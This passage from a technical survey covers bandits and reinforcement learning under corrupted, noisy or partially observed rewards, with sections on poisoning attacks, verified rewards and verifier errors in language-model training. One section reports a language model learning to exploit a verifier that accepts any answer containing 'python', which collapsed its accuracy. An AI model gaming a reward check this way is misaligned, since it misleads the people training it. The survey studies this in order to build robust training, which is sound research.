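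An adversary with a budget of order $\log T$ can defeat this algorithm by making the best arm look bad at the start, so that the agent drops it and never tries it again. If the agent knows the budget $C$, it can add $C/n$ to the margin of error for an arm it has pulled $n$ times, and it then keeps the best arm with high probability. But it also keeps a bad arm for longer, about $\log T/\Delta^2 + C/\Delta$ pulls, which adds roughly $C$ to the regret even if no corruption occurs.

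Lykouris and colleagues wanted an algorithm that doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. They run about $\log_2 T$ copies of active arm elimination side by side, which they call layers. Each layer keeps its own averages and its own list of surviving arms. In every round, the agent does the following:

1. It picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and gives any leftover probability to layer 1.
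2. That layer pulls whichever of its surviving arms it has pulled least, and updates its average.
3. If the layer's averages now show that an arm is clearly worse than another, the agent removes the arm from that layer and from all faster layers.
4. If the layer has no arms left, the agent pulls a surviving arm from the fastest layer that has one.

Suppose $C$ is 1,000. Layer 10 acts in about one round in 1,024, and a weak adversary can't tell which rounds those will be, so layer 10 receives about one of the 1,000 units of corruption. Its margin of error is wide enough to allow for that. The faster layers may wrongly drop the best arm and keep pulling a bad one, but layer 10 will eventually identify the bad arm and remove it from those layers too. If this leaves a faster layer with no arms, the agent uses a slower layer that still has the best arm.

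The correction takes time, because layer 10 needs about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls of the bad arm and makes only one pull in every 1,024 rounds. The regret from that arm is therefore about $C/\Delta$, ignoring logarithms. With high probability, the total regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{i}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where the sum runs over all arms except the best and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Lykouris and colleagues note that the same guarantee holds in true reward.

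The scheme relies on the adversary being weak. Once the fast layers have dropped an arm, only slower layers pull it, so a strong adversary could recognize those rounds and save its whole budget for them.

### How the cost became additive

In this bound, corruption multiplies the ordinary cost of learning. A unit of corruption costs a hundred times as much when the gap is 0.01 as when it is 1. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found an algorithm, BARBAR, whose regret against a weak adversary is at most of order

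$$KC+\sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right).$$

BARBAR never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs that grow roughly fourfold in length. At the start of each epoch, it estimates each arm's gap $\hat{\Delta}_i$ from the previous epoch alone and plans to pull arm $i$ in proportion to $1/\hat{\Delta}_i^2$. In epoch $m$ it keeps every estimate at or above about $2^{-m}$, which limits how often it pulls any arm. It makes the pulls in random order.

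The random order spreads the corruption evenly. If an epoch has $N$ rounds and $C'$ units of corruption, an arm with $n$ pulls receives about $C'n/N$ of it, so its average reward shifts by about $C'/N$. An arm whose gap is much larger than that still looks bad, but one with a smaller gap may look good, and the agent may give it up to a small multiple of $N$ pulls in the next epoch. Each of these pulls adds at most about $C'/N$ regret, so the mistake adds about $C'$ for that arm and $KC'$ over all $K$ arms. The mistake's effect on later gap estimates shrinks eightfold with each epoch while the epochs grow only fourfold, so the regret it causes in later epochs adds up to a similar amount.

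With 10 arms, a million rounds and the gaps that are hardest for learning, $\sqrt{K/T}$, regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 3,200, even without corruption. BARBAR can tolerate a $C$ of about 300 before corruption costs as much again. The earlier bound is of order $K^{1.5}C\sqrt{T}$ here, which exceeds a million once $C$ is above 32. (These figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

The factor $K$ in $KC$ is a real weakness of BARBAR. If the best arm has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the adversary reports 0 for the best arm throughout one long epoch, the agent loses its earlier estimates. It then pulls every arm about $C$ times in the next epoch and incurs regret of about $(K-1)C$. Gupta and colleagues reduce the regret from corruption to roughly $C$ for an agent that is given $C$, but leave open whether an agent that isn't given $C$ can do as well.

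### What a strong adversary gains when C is unknown

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, analyse a simple attack. The adversary picks a mediocre arm as its target and reports 0 whenever the agent pulls any other arm. The target then looks like the best arm, with a gap equal to its own mean $\mu$. If the agent's regret would be at most $\rho$ in an uncorrupted bandit with these reported rewards, it pulls the other arms at most $\rho/\mu$ times on average, so the total corruption is only about $\rho/\mu$. The agent pulls the mediocre arm in nearly every round, so its true regret grows linearly with time.

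An adversary therefore needs only a small budget to attack an efficient learner. If $\rho$ is of order $\log T$, the required budget is also of order $\log T$. Rangi and colleagues prove that this order is exact for the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm (UCB), which always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. UCB pulls every arm at least about $\log T$ times regardless of the rewards it receives, and no attack with a budget of smaller order can force linear regret.

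The same reasoning shows why an agent needs to know $C$ to guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{T}+C$ against a strong adversary. If it doesn't know $C$, its regret without corruption must be of order $\sqrt{T}$, so an attack with a budget of order $\sqrt{T}$ can make its regret linear. An agent that knows $C$ can explore enough that the attack would require more corruption than the adversary's budget allows.

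### Linear bandits and MDPs

In a *linear bandit*, each action is a list of $d$ numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown but shared by all actions, so trying one action reveals something about the others. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) lists the best rates for regret measured in true reward, ignoring logarithmic factors.

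| Adversary | Best guarantee | Value for d = 10, T = 1,000,000, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $d\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{d}\,C$ | 13,000 |
| Strong | $d\sqrt{T}+dC$ | 20,000 |

Lower bounds match both rows. The term $dC$ comes from examples like the hidden good arm, where each of $d$ arms gives no information about the others. An algorithm for the strong case with fixed weights has existed since 2022. Di and Gu prove the same rate when a second adversary also changes the true weights from round to round. Their method requires knowing $C$, and it is impractical with infinitely many actions because it replaces the actions with a finite list whose length grows exponentially with $d$.

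In an episodic MDP, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, returns to a starting state and begins again. A bandit is the special case with one step per episode, as *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. With longer episodes, the adversary may also change where actions lead, so the budget $C$ has to cover changes to transitions as well as rewards.

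Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure the corruption in an episode as the largest change, over all states and actions, to the reward plus the expected value of the next state. Their adversary is weak, and the agent doesn't know $C$. They compare their bound with those of two earlier papers, including *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), by Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun. The table assumes a million episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1, and leaves out logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps.

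| Source | Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun | $(1+C)\sqrt{T}+C^2$ | 111,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | $\sqrt{T}+C^2$ | 11,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}+C$ | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The bound of Wei and colleagues matches a known lower bound in its dependence on $T$ and $C$, so later work can improve it only in other respects. If the best policy beats every other by at least $\Delta$ per episode, Wei and colleagues can replace the $\sqrt{T}$ in their bound with $1/\Delta$ whenever $1/\Delta$ is smaller.

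The method resembles the layered race. It maintains several learning algorithms, each designed for a different guess at $C$, and runs one chosen at random in each episode. An algorithm with a low guess learns quickly but may underestimate the corruption, while one with a high guess is safe but slow. A supervising algorithm compares them and is designed to do nearly as well as the best one.

### Why some bounds contain √C

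Several recent papers report a corruption term that grows only with $\sqrt{C}$. This does not contradict the lower bound of $C/2$, because these papers count regret in the rewards that the agent observes. In the example with arms A and B, both arms give an observed reward of 1/2 for the first $2C$ rounds, so by that count the agent has no regret in those rounds.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves a bound of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$ for episodic MDPs, where $U$ bounds the regret without corruption and grows only as $\log^2 T$. It defines regret using the observed losses. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) proves a bound that grows with $\log T+\sqrt{C}$ when there are finitely many actions. That bound can't hold for true reward either, because the two-armed example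 fits the paper's model.

The square root has a short derivation. Write $\mathrm{Reg}$ for regret in true reward and $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}$ for regret in observed reward. For algorithms of this kind, the analysis typically shows that $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}\le\sqrt{U\cdot\mathrm{Reg}}$. The two regrets differ by at most $2C$, so

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}\le\sqrt{U(\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}+2C)}, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}\le U+\sqrt{2UC}.$$

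To return to true reward, we have to add $2C$ again:

$$\mathrm{Reg}\le U+\sqrt{2UC}+2C\le 2U+\tfrac52 C.$$

With $U=100$ and $C=10{,}000$, the regret bound is about 1,500 in observed reward and 21,500 in true reward, and no algorithm can guarantee less than 5,000 in true reward. Wei and colleagues make the same conversion from observed to true reward in their comparison, which turns an earlier bound's $\sqrt{C}$ term into a $C$ term.

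The conversion also resolves the question that Gupta and colleagues left open, at least for expected regret. A bandit with $K$ arms is a linear bandit in $K$ dimensions, and Zhao and Tan cite linear bandit algorithms that don't take $C$ as an input and have a bound of the form $U+\sqrt{UC}$. When regret is measured in true reward, the corruption term for these algorithms is of order $C$, without the factor $K$.

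Gupta and colleagues argue that regret should be measured in true reward when the corruption comes from click fraud or fake reviews. An algorithm built for fully adversarial rewards can keep its regret in observed reward at order $\sqrt{T}$ for any $C$, but it may do so by offsetting large losses in uncorrupted rounds with gains in corrupted ones.

Even when regret is measured in observed reward, $\sqrt{C}$ isn't always achievable. Lykouris and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose regret is logarithmic without corruption can, with constant probability, lose an amount of order $C$. The $\sqrt{C}$ bounds don't contradict this result because they concern expected regret, in which good runs offset bad ones. Zhao and Tan construct a linear bandit with infinitely many actions in which every algorithm loses at least order $C^{2/3}$ when $C$ is about $\sqrt{T}$. Some of its actions are almost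 as good as the best one, so a little corruption can change which action looks best.

Wei and colleagues show that standard algorithms for some linear problems have a $\sqrt{CT}$ term in their regret, measured in true reward. Since $C$ is at most of order $T$, this is usually a weaker guarantee than a term of $C$. With $C=100$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{CT}$ is 10,000, while $C$ is 100. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Wei and colleagues achieve $\sqrt{T}+C$ only with an algorithm that takes too long to run. Their efficient algorithm has the $\sqrt{CT}$ term.

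### A permanent fault exhausts any budget

None of these bounds is useful in a CRMDP with a permanently corrupt state. The shower sensor reads 1 when the true reward is 0, and the weak adversary's budget includes corruption of rewards the agent doesn't see. The shower therefore adds 1 to the total corruption $C$ on every step, even if the robot is elsewhere. After $T$ steps $C$ equals $T$, so a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}+C$ is larger than the robot's maximum possible regret.

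Counting only the readings that the robot receives doesn't solve the problem, because the total then depends on how often the robot enters the shower, and the designer can't state it in advance. If the designer guesses, the robot may become very confident in a false conclusion. Suppose the robot assumes that $C$ is at most 100. After 500 visits with a reading of 1 each time, it calculates that the average reading is off by at most 0.2 and concludes that showering is worth at least 0.8, when the true value is still 0.

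A budget suits temporary faults, such as a sensor that fails for 500 steps and then recovers. It can also describe permanent but tiny errors. If every reading is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then $C$ is at most $\varepsilon T$ and the robot loses an amount of order $\varepsilon$ per step, as it does when it plans with a reward estimate that is off by up to $\varepsilon$ in every state. A majority vote among observers can overcome permanent faults of any size in a few states, whereas a budget allows faults in every state as long as they are brief or small.

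### Paying for verified rewards

An agent can avoid the dependence on $C$ altogether if it can sometimes see a reward that the adversary can't corrupt. Rangi and colleagues let the agent *verify* a pull, for example through an audit or a secure connection, to see its true reward. Verification takes a lot of resources, so they ask how few verified pulls are enough.

Their simplest method has two stages. The agent verifies every pull until it has identified the best arm with a probability of error of at most $1/T$. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback. The expected number of verified pulls and the expected regret are at most of order

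$$\sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}.$$

Neither depends on $C$, so the guarantee holds even if a strong adversary corrupts every unverified reading. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the agent needs about 1,400 verified pulls, ignoring constants. Squaring the number of rounds, to a trillion, only doubles the number of verified pulls, while reducing the gap to 0.01 with a million rounds multiplies it by 100.

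Rangi and colleagues prove that regret of order $\log T$ requires on the order of $\log T$ verified pulls. Sublinear regret requires fewer, because for a fixed gap the chance of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially with the number of verified pulls. The average loss therefore tends to zero as long as that number keeps growing with $T$, however slowly.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent has a fixed allowance of $B$ verified pulls and the gaps may be arbitrarily small. Against an adversary with no budget limit, every agent's worst-case regret is then at least of order

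$$T\sqrt{K/B}.$$

With $B/K$ verified pulls per arm, the agent can't reliably detect gaps smaller than about $\sqrt{K/B}$, and the unverified readings may contain no information. It can therefore lose about $\sqrt{K/B}$ in reward every round. For 10 arms, 1,000 verified pulls and a million rounds, the total regret is about 100,000, and halving it takes four times as many verified pulls. If each verified pull counts as one unit of regret, the total is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as for an agent that has to average noisy readings before it acts.

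When the adversary is weak and has a budget $C$, the agent can combine both defences. Rangi and colleagues modify BARBAR so that it uses the verified pulls to check its other averages. If an arm's average in some epoch is too far from its verified average, the agent moves it back to the edge of a margin around the verified one. Apart from the usual cost of learning and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

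$$K\min\!\left\{C,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{B/K}}\right\}.$$

In the same example, the verified pulls improve this bound only if $C$ exceeds about 100,000, or an average of 0.1 per round. For smaller budgets, BARBAR without them gives as good a bound.

Rangi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, but a CRMDP is easier than a bandit in one respect. Its true rewards contain no noise, so one verified reading per state reveals $R$ exactly. A robot in a house with 25 rooms would need 25 verified readings, one per room, no matter how many sensors were broken or how long it ran. Those readings would have to reach the robot through a channel that the faults don't affect.

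## Feedback through a known noisy or partial channel

An agent doesn't need verified rewards if it knows how its channel distorts them and can reverse the distortion. When the errors are random, the robot can't determine a room's true reward from a single reading, but it can still work out the room's average reward if it knows how often each error occurs.

### Reversing a random flip

Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and on each visit the sensor reports the wrong one with probability $e$, independently of earlier visits. If a room's average true reward is $\mu$, its average reading is

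$$(1-e)\mu + e(1-\mu) = e + (1-2e)\mu.$$

These errors don't average to zero. When $e$ is 0.4, a room that is always worth 1 has an average reading of only 0.6. The robot can correct for this by replacing each reading $\hat{r}$ with

$$\frac{\hat{r}-e}{1-2e}.$$

At $e=0.4$, a reading of 1 becomes 3 and a reading of 0 becomes −2. Neither is a possible reward, but the average in each room equals the true reward. In a room with reward 1 the average is $0.6\times3-0.4\times2=1$, and in a room with reward 0 it is $0.4\times3-0.6\times2=0$.

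The corrected readings vary more than the raw ones, because dividing by $1-2e$ multiplies the variance by $1/(1-2e)^2$. The last column of the table shows how many readings the robot must average for a typical error of 0.05 when the room's true reward is constant.

| Flip rate e | Increase in variance | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 56 |
| 0.25 | 4 times | 300 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 2,400 |
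| 0.45 | 100 times | 9,900 |
| 0.49 | 2,500 times | 250,000 |

At $e=\tfrac12$ each reading gives no information. The readings become useful again when $e$ is above one half, and a sensor that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right, provided the robot knows which it has, which the agent in the No Free Lunch theorem does not.

The correction also works only if the error is drawn anew on each visit, so it doesn't help in a corrupt state of a CRMDP, where the error is always the same.

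When $e$ is the same everywhere, a robot that only has to pick the best room can skip the correction, because the best room still has the highest average reading. The correction matters if the robot can choose how long a task lasts. Suppose finishing the dishes earns 1 and ends the episode, while every other step earns 0. With $e=0.1$, the robot seems to earn 0.1 for each step it delays, so it may prefer never to finish.

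### More than two possible rewards

Wang, Liu and Li, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, treat any finite list of rewards $R_1,\dots,R_M$. Their confusion matrix $C$ has entries $C_{jk}$, the probability that a true reward of $R_j$ produces a reading of $R_k$. The agent needs a substitute value $h_k$ for each reading such that the substitutes average to the true reward:

$$\sum_k C_{jk}h_k = R_j \quad\text{for every } j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Ch=R.$$

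If $C$ is invertible, the solution is $h=C^{-1}R$. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these substitutes converges to the correct values. For a version that learns in phases, they show that noise multiplies the number of samples needed by at most order $1/\det(C)^2$. With two rewards and a flip rate of $e$ for both, the determinant is $1-2e$, which gives the factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ in the table above.

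When there are three or more possible reward values, noise can change which policy looks best even if the noise is the same in every room. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* also allows for this possibility. Suppose the kitchen is always worth 0.5, while the hall is worth 1 on 40 percent of visits and 0 on the rest. If the sensor misreads 40 percent of the 0.5 rewards as 0 and is otherwise accurate, the average reading is 0.3 in the kitchen and 0.4 in the hall, so the hall looks better even though the kitchen is worth more on average. The robot can correct this by counting each reading of 0.5 as $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$.

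Invertibility is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the sensor reads 0 and 1 correctly but reports 0.5 as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The matrix $C$ isn't invertible, since its middle row is the average of the other two, but the readings still average to the true reward. An agent that needs only average rewards needs some $h$ with $Ch=R$, which exists whenever $R$, the list of rewards, is a linear combination of the columns of $C$. If the sensor reported both 0 and 0.5 as 0, no such $h$ would exist.

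### When some arms are noisier than others

Noise that varies between actions can reverse their ranking even when rewards are only 0 or 1.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Flip rate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average reading | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Corrected average | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An agent that trusts its readings settles on arm B and loses 0.2 per step, so its regret grows linearly. If the agent knows both flip rates, it can correct the readings and choose arm A.

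Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, work out the price of this correction. In their bandits, each arm $a$ has a known function $g_a$ that turns its average reward $\mu_a$ into its average reading $\lambda_a$. Let arm 1 be the best, and let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between its average reward and that of arm $a$. They prove that any algorithm that does well on every such problem has a regret of at least about

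$$\sum_{a\neq1}\frac{\Delta_a}{d(\lambda_a,\,g_a(\mu_1))}\,\log T, \qquad d(x,y)=x\log\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the average reading from arm $a$ is from what it would be if the arm were as good as the best one. The smaller $d$ is, the more often the agent has to pull arm $a$ to rule out that possibility. Gajane and colleagues also give two algorithms whose regret matches this bound for large $T$.

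Only the noise on the inferior arms appears in the bound. In the table, the noisy arm, A, is the better one, and the bound is about 26 over a million steps. If arm B had the flip rate of 0.4 and arm A had none, the bound would be about 860. Noise on the best arm adds little regret because the agent pulls that arm most of the time and so collects plenty of readings from it.

The functions $g_a$ must also be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If an arm with average reward $x$ gave an average reading of $x(1-x)$, average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 would both give 0.16, and the agent could never tell them apart.

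The agent can actually know the flip rate when users add the noise themselves to protect their privacy. In *randomised response*, each user makes a private random draw, with published odds, to decide whether to report truthfully or falsely. Privacy loss is commonly measured by $\epsilon$, which limits how much any report can reveal. The best scheme for a given $\epsilon$ flips answers with probability $1/(1+e^{\epsilon})$, where $e$ here is the base of natural logarithms. At $\epsilon=1$, users flip 27 percent of their answers, and the regret bound is multiplied by 4.7.

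### When the flip rate is unknown

An agent may be unable to estimate the flip rate from its own readings. If the sensor reads 1 on 56 percent of an arm's pulls, the arm's average reward could be 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.4, or 0.56 with no noise, and more pulls won't show which. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the confusion matrix only when each action in each state has a fixed reward. If the sensor then reads 1 on 60 percent of visits to a room, either the reward is 1 and the flip rate is 0.4, or the reward is 0 and the flip rate is 0.6. The agent can rule out the second case if it knows that the sensor is right more often than wrong.

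A rough estimate of the flip rate may be enough to rank the arms correctly. In the two-arm example, an agent that assumes a rate of 0.3 for arm A instead of 0.4 gets a corrected average of 0.65, which is too low but still above arm B's 0.6. The ranking is right for any assumed rate between 0.2 and 0.5.

Otherwise the agent needs some examples with known true rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculate how many. Let $\rho_0$ be the probability of reading a true 0 as 1, let $\rho_1$ be the probability of reading a true 1 as 0, and let $J=1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, which generalises $1-2e$. To estimate $J$ to within a fraction $\delta$ of its value, with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, it is enough to have

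$$\frac{2}{\delta^2J^2}\log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

examples of each true reward. For $J=0.46$, an error of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, that is about 4,100 of each. El Mansouri and colleagues had 747 of each, enough to guarantee only an error of about 24 percent.

### Language models with imperfect verifiers

They developed this method for language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier awards 1 if it accepts a model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", or accept a faulty program because the tests don't cover the fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4 percent of answers and wrongly accepted none, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier had error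 rates of 16.2 and 33.6 percent, so $J$ was about 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how training proceeds when these errors are random. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then on average

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At $J=0$ the model learns nothing. In experiments with artificial noise, a small model that was learning to write Python code switched from improving to getting worse at about $J=0$.

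Rad and colleagues conclude that noise mainly affects the speed of learning, not the final result, as long as $J$ is positive, but the slowdown can be severe. In their model, $p$ eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if the verifier accepts every correct answer, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes rejects one. Reducing wrong answers by a further factor of 100 then multiplies the total training time by 100 instead of 10.

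The standard training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), cancels the usual correction. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the result stays the same if you add a constant to every reward or multiply them all by a positive number, which is all the usual correction does. They instead divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, or use a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide at all. The constant still cancels in that variant, so the correction only multiplies every reward by $1/J$.

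The multiplication matters because training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Noise shrinks the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by a factor of $J$ but leaves the penalty unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this makes the final accuracy strictly lower than with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that this is compatible with the result of Rad and colleagues, whose model reaches full accuracy only without the penalty.

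In tests on school maths problems, El Mansouri and colleagues used a reward model that, by their estimate, rejected 39 percent of correct answers and accepted 2 percent of incorrect ones. The correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. But they measured the 2 percent figure by changing some numbers in correct answers, and a language model's own mistakes may be harder to catch. In a test with artificial noise, a model trained with the correction scored 71.0 percent, while one trained on clean rewards scored 65.7 percent. Noisy rewards can't contain more information than clean ones, so part of the benefit probably comes from giving rewards more weight relative to the penalty.

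*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *forward correction* that needs only $\rho_1$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected answers a weight of $\rho_1-1$. The average weight is then zero for a correct answer and $-J$ for an incorrect one, so training pushes the model away from incorrect answers. The paper estimates $\rho_1$ by sending a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model and counting how many it overturns. With this estimate, the correction raised four models' average accuracy on six sets of maths problems by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the rule-based checker alone.

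It is less clear why the method works. The weights are the observed reward minus the constant $1-\rho_1$, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the direction of the average update, for the same reason that the offset cancels in decoupled approval. So under the paper's own assumptions, the uncorrected rewards already give an average update in the right direction. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that accuracy hardly changed when they gave the method a wrong value of $\rho_1$. The benefit may instead come from skipping GRPO's normalisation, as the corrected versions do.

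### When the error depends on the answer

A flip rate fully describes the noise only if errors don't depend on what the model writes. Cai and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition, in which the verifier wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. Uncorrected training reduced accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9 percent.

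Wrong answer keys are a harder case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that none of five modified algorithms, including the forward correction, did better than plain GRPO on data containing labels verified to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi add that the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, and that the forward correction failed even with the true noise rates. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so $J$ is negative for that question regardless of its average over the whole set.

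Questions don't behave like separate bandits, however, because a network applies what it learns from one question to others. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30 percent of questions were reversed, although the average $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

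The worst errors are the ones the model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies a verifier that accepts any answer containing the word "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, training with this verifier reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When the trigger worked only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50 percent the model stopped exploiting it. This resembles the reversed ranking of arms A and B. A wrong answer with a trigger that always works earns 1, while trying to answer correctly earns about 0.86 on average, and a wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time averages only 0.5. If few of the model's early answers contain the trigger, an estimate of $J$ from those answers won't reveal the problem.

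Errors that the model can't trigger at will do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines weak test suites for programs, which miss some bugs but still have a positive $J$. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow during training in any of the three model families tested. But in one run, close to half of the wrongly awarded reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

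A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids estimating these rates. It learns only from rejections in which the verifier is highly confident, and treats accepted answers as merely not disproved. The drawback is that the model learns what to avoid from a rejection, but not what to do instead.

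### Partial monitoring

In all these cases the feedback is about the reward of the chosen action, but in *partial monitoring* it doesn't have to be. In each round an opponent secretly picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. Together these determine a loss, which the learner never sees, and a signal, which it does see. The learner knows in advance the loss and signal for each combination. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action for the same outcomes.

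*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses the example of a spam filter that can ask its user about a message, incurring a loss of $c$.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Signal if spam | Signal if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Ask | $c$ | $c$ | "spam" | "genuine" |

The *signal matrix* of an action has a column for each outcome and a row for each signal, with a 1 wherever that outcome produces that signal. For the spam filter these matrices are

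$$S_{\text{block}}=S_{\text{deliver}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{ask}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $u$ lists how often each outcome occurs, then $S_au$ lists how often the learner sees each signal when it plays action $a$. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, the learner needs the difference in their average losses, $(\ell_a-\ell_b)\cdot u$, where $\ell_a$ is the row of losses for action $a$. It can estimate this difference for every $u$ if and only if $\ell_a-\ell_b$ is a linear combination of rows from the signal matrices of the actions it plays. The condition $Ch=R$ for noisy rewards has the same form.

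The difficulty of a game depends on which actions supply those rows. Two actions are *neighbours* if the outcome frequencies for which each is best share a border, and not just a corner. A game is *globally observable* if the learner can estimate the difference between any two neighbours when it may play every action. It is *locally observable* if the learner can do so by playing only actions that are optimal wherever those two neighbours tie. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every finite game belongs to one of four classes, with these worst-case regrets:

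| Class of game | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbouring actions | 0 | $c=0$ |
| Locally observable | $\sqrt{T}$ | $0<c\le\tfrac12$ |
| Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | $c>\tfrac12$ |
| Not globally observable | $T$ | can't ask |

If asking is free, the filter can ask about every message and never loses anything.

Now let $c=0.2$, and let $p$ be the share of genuine messages. Blocking loses $p$ on average, delivering loses $1-p$ and asking loses 0.2, so asking is best when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Blocking and asking are neighbours, and the difference between their losses is

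$$\ell_{\text{block}}-\ell_{\text{ask}}=(-0.2,\ 0.8)=-0.2\,(1,0)+0.8\,(0,1).$$

Both rows on the right belong to asking, one of the two actions the filter is comparing. The same is true of the pair delivering and asking, so the game is locally observable.

At $c=0.6$ asking is never the best action, because the better of blocking and delivering has an expected loss of at most 0.5. Blocking and delivering are now neighbours that tie at $p=0.5$, and their loss vectors differ by $(-1,1)$. Their signal matrices contain only the row $(1,1)$, and no multiple of it equals $(-1,1)$. The filter therefore has to ask to learn which guess is better, even though asking always has a higher expected loss than the better guess, so the game is globally but not locally observable.

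At exactly $c=0.5$, asking is optimal only at the tie, so it counts as a permitted action and regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$. By 2014, Bartók and colleagues had classified almost all finite games except those with actions like this one, which are never the only best choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) attributes the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to earlier work by Bartók and colleagues, and the linear rate to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer.

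A spam filter that can't request labels receives the same empty signal every time. If all messages are spam, it loses 1 whenever it delivers, and if all are genuine, it loses 1 whenever it blocks. The regrets in these two cases add up to $T$, so its worst-case regret is at least $T/2$.

Even in a locally observable game, the learner may have to multiply its signals by large numbers to estimate a difference. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) proves a regret bound of

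$$v\,k^{3/2}\sqrt{8T\log k}$$

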